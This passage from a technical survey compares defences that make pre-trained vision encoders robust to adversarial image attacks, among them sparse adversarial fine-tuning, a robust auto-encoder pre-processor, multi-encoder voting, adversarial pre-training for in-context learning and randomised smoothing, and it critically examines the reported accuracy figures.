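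They instead choose which of the original weights to train. They recorded the adversarial gradients of every weight in ViT-B, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, and found that the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in an adversarially trained model cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so those weights matter to the whole network, not only to its robustness.

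The method, called SAFT, spends one pass over the training data scoring the weights, then trains only the top 5% of those in the attention and feed-forward layers. Compared with LoRA on CIFAR-10, at $\epsilon = 8/255$:

- on ViT-B, clean accuracy was 3.04 points higher and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2.83 points higher, with 3.1 million trained weights instead of 4.7 million;
- on the smaller ViT-S, robust accuracy was 2.99 points higher under PGD and 3.50 points higher under AutoAttack;
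- on Swin-B, another vision transformer, it was 3.67 and 3.35 points higher, with similar clean accuracy.

On ViT-B, SAFT even beat full adversarial training under all four attacks tested. These results are more trustworthy than many in this field because the attacks had complete access to the model and SAFT adds no component that could interfere with them.

SAFT doesn't reduce the arithmetic, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the backward pass still computes the full gradient. The memory saving is also small for an encoder of this size. They trained on a 24 GB card with an optimiser that keeps one running average per weight, so the gradients and averages for all 86 million weights take about 0.7 GB at 32 bits. The saving would matter more for a much larger model, but the scoring pass would then be a problem because it keeps a score for every weight, which would take 28 GB at 32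 bits for 7 billion weights.

Other work applies adversarial training to adapters for models that combine images with text. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) varies the strength of the attack during training. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains adapters for CLIP on a few examples per class and reports significantly better robustness to FGSM and PGD attacks. Training on few examples may save more computation than training few weights. With 16 pictures in each of ten classes, one pass of 7-step adversarial training takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass over 1,280 pictures.

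The adapter's position affects compute less in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because generating an attack on the input requires backpropagating through the entire encoder. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) adds LoRA only to the projection head at the end of the encoder, which keeps the adapter small and easy to move between types of input but doesn't avoid that full backward pass.

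### A robust pre-processor

Liu and colleagues avoid this by training a small network without using the encoder and putting it in front of the encoder. The network is an auto-encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. If an attacked picture and its original compress to nearly the same numbers, the encoder receives nearly the same picture in both cases.

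The training loss has two parts:

$$\sum_x \lVert D(C(x)) - x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max_{x^{\text{adv}}}\, \ell_{\text{con}}\big(C(x^{\text{adv}}),\,C(x)\big)$$

$C$ compresses the picture and $D$ reconstructs it. The first part of the training loss keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second part is a contrastive loss, like those used to pre-train encoders, with the attacked picture and its original as the matching pair. Neither part needs labels. The user then trains an ordinary head on clean pictures that have gone through the pre-processor.

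Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an attack can raise the classifier's loss above its clean loss, and this bound shrinks as the contrastive loss does. The bound includes a constant that measures how sharply the final prediction can change when the compressed numbers change. It covers everything after the compression, including the frozen encoder, and could be very large. The proof therefore supports the design but doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

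On the planes and cars, the pre-processor with an ordinary head scored 80.28% under PGD, compared with 65.76% for adversarial training of the head alone. The next table covers harder tasks, and each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under 20-step PGD, then under AutoAttack. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ was 4/255 for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets.

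| Dataset | No pre-processor | Robust pre-processor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56 / 1.19 / 5.08 | 79.31 / 40.31 / 66.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.11 / 4.39 / 9.79 | 80.14 / 56.59 / 18.25 |
| Imagenette | 96.89 / 21.57 / 1.69 | 83.84 / 54.80 / 60.68 |

The AutoAttack results are hard to believe. A picture counts as safe under AutoAttack only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the suite, so accuracy should normally be lower than under PGD. On CIFAR-10 it was 26 points higher. It was also higher for the model with no pre-processor, which suggests a fault in how the researchers ran the suite. The lower of the pre-processor's two robust accuracies for each dataset is the safer estimate. For CIFAR-100 that is 18.25%, slightly worse than the 18.48% for an auto-encoder trained without any attacks. The PGD figures may also be too high. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 47.99% with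 10 steps to 40.31% with 20, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

The researchers let the PGD attacker calculate gradients through the pre-processor, the encoder and the head together. This makes the attack adaptive, meaning it is designed with knowledge of the defence, which is the right test for a pre-processor. But they trained the pre-processor with single-step attacks, a shortcut that can cause catastrophic overfitting.

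For small pictures, the pre-processor has 18 million weights, about 6% as many as the encoder. On Imagenette, training it and the head took 11.3 hours on an A100, a data-centre card, compared with 22.3 hours for adversarial training of the whole encoder. On CIFAR-100, the times were 8.0 and 19.6 hours, but the 8.0 hours don't include the 7.3 hours the researchers spent fine-tuning the encoder on clean CIFAR-100 pictures. That fine-tuning changed the encoder, and including its time removes most of the saving.

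The method also needs a lot of data. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 14.33% with half of CIFAR-10's training images and 8.43% with a tenth. Reusing a pre-processor trained on another dataset might help. One trained on CIFAR-10 scored 55.16% on CIFAR-100, close to the result with CIFAR-100's own pre-processor, but one trained on CIFAR-100 scored only 10.84% on CIFAR-10.

Direct adversarial training may be better for a user who can choose a smaller encoder. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-B that Wang and colleagues used to study the weights had 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, both higher than the pre-processor's results. They ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card.

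### Tuning an encoder once for several tasks

An attacker can download a public encoder and use it to compute one pattern that disrupts many pictures, without knowing which classifiers other people will build on the encoder. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, try to protect against such patterns with a single round of adversarial tuning that serves many tasks.

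Their method, ZePAD, uses three encoders. Two are public encoders that learned from unlabelled pictures in different ways, which makes it harder for one pattern to fool both. The user tunes these two on adversarial examples. The user trains the third locally on clean pictures only, to preserve ordinary accuracy. Each encoder gets its own head, and the heads vote with weights that depend on their confidence. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from head $i$, its weight is proportional to

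$$c_i = m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

If the local head is 90% confident and the other two are 60% confident, the local head gets 65% of the vote. The idea is that the local head will be the most confident on clean pictures and the tuned heads on attacked ones.

The next table shows averages over 11 public ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 10/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, as percentages.

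| Task | No defence | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 | ZePAD, tuned on the task's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.63 / 52.03 | 84.86 / 73.19 | 82.51 / 73.13 |
| Traffic signs | 79.18 / 17.22 | 83.30 / 55.00 | 94.51 / 74.93 |
| House numbers | 66.41 / 13.11 | 77.12 / 59.47 | 94.59 / 86.97 |

Tuning once carries over to other tasks, but tuning on the task's own data works much better for signs and house numbers. A user who wants the best results therefore has to train again for each task.

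The title's claim of "zero sacrifice" holds for most averages but not for every encoder. With SupCon, one of the strongest encoders, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.22% to 92.39%. The large gains on house numbers also reflect an uneven comparison, because the undefended classifier has one encoder and ZePAD has three, including one trained on local pictures.

These robust accuracies aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables, because one pattern that has to work on every picture is a weaker attack than PGD, which calculates a separate change for each. In the main tests, the attacker knows the training method and data of the victim's public encoder but doesn't attack all three encoders together, which seems to matter a great deal. In a test on animal photographs, combining three encoders without any adversarial tuning raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 59.40%, and tuning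 raised it further to 74.71%. More than half of the gain therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't targeted, and an attacker who knew about them could try to fool all three at once.

Lei and colleagues aim to avoid extra computation beyond standard fine-tuning, but ZePAD tunes two encoders adversarially for 20 passes over the data and trains a third. Each prediction takes three encoder passes. This is manageable with ResNet-18s but would be demanding with larger encoders.

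### Letting the provider do the adversarial training

If the company that pre-trains a model also trained it adversarially, every user could inherit the robustness. The company would pay for the extra computing once and could recover the cost through licence fees. Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that robustness can be inherited this way in a simplified setting.

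In this setting, the provider trains a transformer on $T$ two-class tasks. The user gives the finished model $N$ clean, labelled examples of a new task in its prompt and asks it to classify another input. This is called in-context learning, and it changes no weights. An attacker may alter the new input but not the examples. Kumano shows that the model's error under attack exceeds the lowest error any classifier could achieve by at most about

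$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

up to a constant factor and with high probability. The provider can shrink the first term by training on more tasks, and the user can shrink the second by supplying more examples. With ordinary pre-training, part of the gap generally remains however much data there is.

The reason is that the best classifier changes when someone attacks it. Suppose the input consists of independent features, and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in one class, $-\mu_i$ in the other, and variance $\lambda_i$. The best weight for that feature is

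$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's size. Take one faint but reliable feature, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and one strong but noisy feature, with mean 1 and variance 1. Without an attack, their weights are 10 and 1. If the attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.35, $\tau$ is about 0.5 and the weights become 0.20 and 0.67. The classifier now relies mostly on the strong feature, because the attacker could easily reverse the faint one. Ordinary pre-training teaches the model to use the first set of weights.

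The theorem's assumptions are far from real models. The data follow bell curves and have only two classes, and every task has the same means and variances apart from a rotation. The transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that ordinary transformers use, and it needs enough layers for the complexity of the data. The main result also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano's proof that gradual training finds these weights covers only a two-layer version with simpler data.

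Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on real images, each reduced to a few hundred numbers. Each task had 50 examples from each of two classes the model had never seen. The attacks were strong, using 100 steps and full access to the model.

| Pre-training | Tiny ImageNet, clean / robust (%) | Caltech-256, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4 / 27.6 | 78.0 / 23.8 |
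| Adversarial | 67.0 / 52.8 | 74.6 / 62.4 |

Adversarial pre-training at least roughly doubled robust accuracy, but 52.8% is hardly better than guessing between two classes. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by ten points, which would affect every user, including those who don't expect attacks. Kumano proves that some such loss can persist even with unlimited data, and notes that the approach's value for large modern models is unknown.

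Evidence from ordinary encoders is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers inherited robustness from an adversarially trained encoder when users trained only the last layer on clean data. In their own two-class test, however, a head on such an encoder scored only 0.74% under a 20-step PGD attack. The table reporting this result repeats one set of figures for two training methods, so the result may be a mistake.

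A user can test a provider's robustness claim directly. Running 20-step PGD on 1,000 test pictures takes 20,000 forward and backward passes, less than half the 50,000 needed for one ordinary pass through the firm's training pictures. The user should test the finished classifier, because fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean pictures does nothing to preserve its robustness.

### Certified robustness by adding noise

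The robust accuracies measured in all these tests depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a proof for each prediction. The user adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that no change to the picture smaller than

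$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter that answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1.

A frozen encoder usually misclassifies very noisy pictures because it wasn't trained on any. Instead of retraining it, the user can put an off-the-shelf denoiser in front, such as a public diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The proof applies to any classifier, so it holds for the denoiser, encoder and head combined. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a public diffusion model and a public classifier without training either. They certified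 correct answers on 71% of ImageNet pictures for changes of size up to 0.5.

All the computing happens at prediction time. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The next table shows the largest change this bound can certify when $\sigma=0.5$, and the time per picture if each copy takes 5 milliseconds.

| Noisy copies | Largest certified change | Time, one copy after another |
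|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | over 8 minutes |

Each copy must pass through both the denoiser and the classifier, and the denoiser may be the larger model. A powerful graphics card could process the copies in batches. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for masked pictures on a ResNet-18, the classifier alone would process 10,000 copies in under two seconds.

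The certified changes are also smaller than they may look. Moving every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 is a change of size 1.74. To certify that, the user would need about 27,000 copies that all agree. If 1% of copies disagree, no number of copies can certify more than 1.16. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change has size 12.2, far more than can be certified. The 0.5 that Carlini and colleagues certified covers moving every value in such a picture by only a third of one brightness level, though it also covers a larger change to a few pixels.

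Within those limits, knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker. The proof holds even if the encoder has a backdoor, as long as the trigger is small enough. A white 3×3-pixel square on a black background is a change of size 5.2, so smoothing at this noise level couldn't certify a prediction against it.
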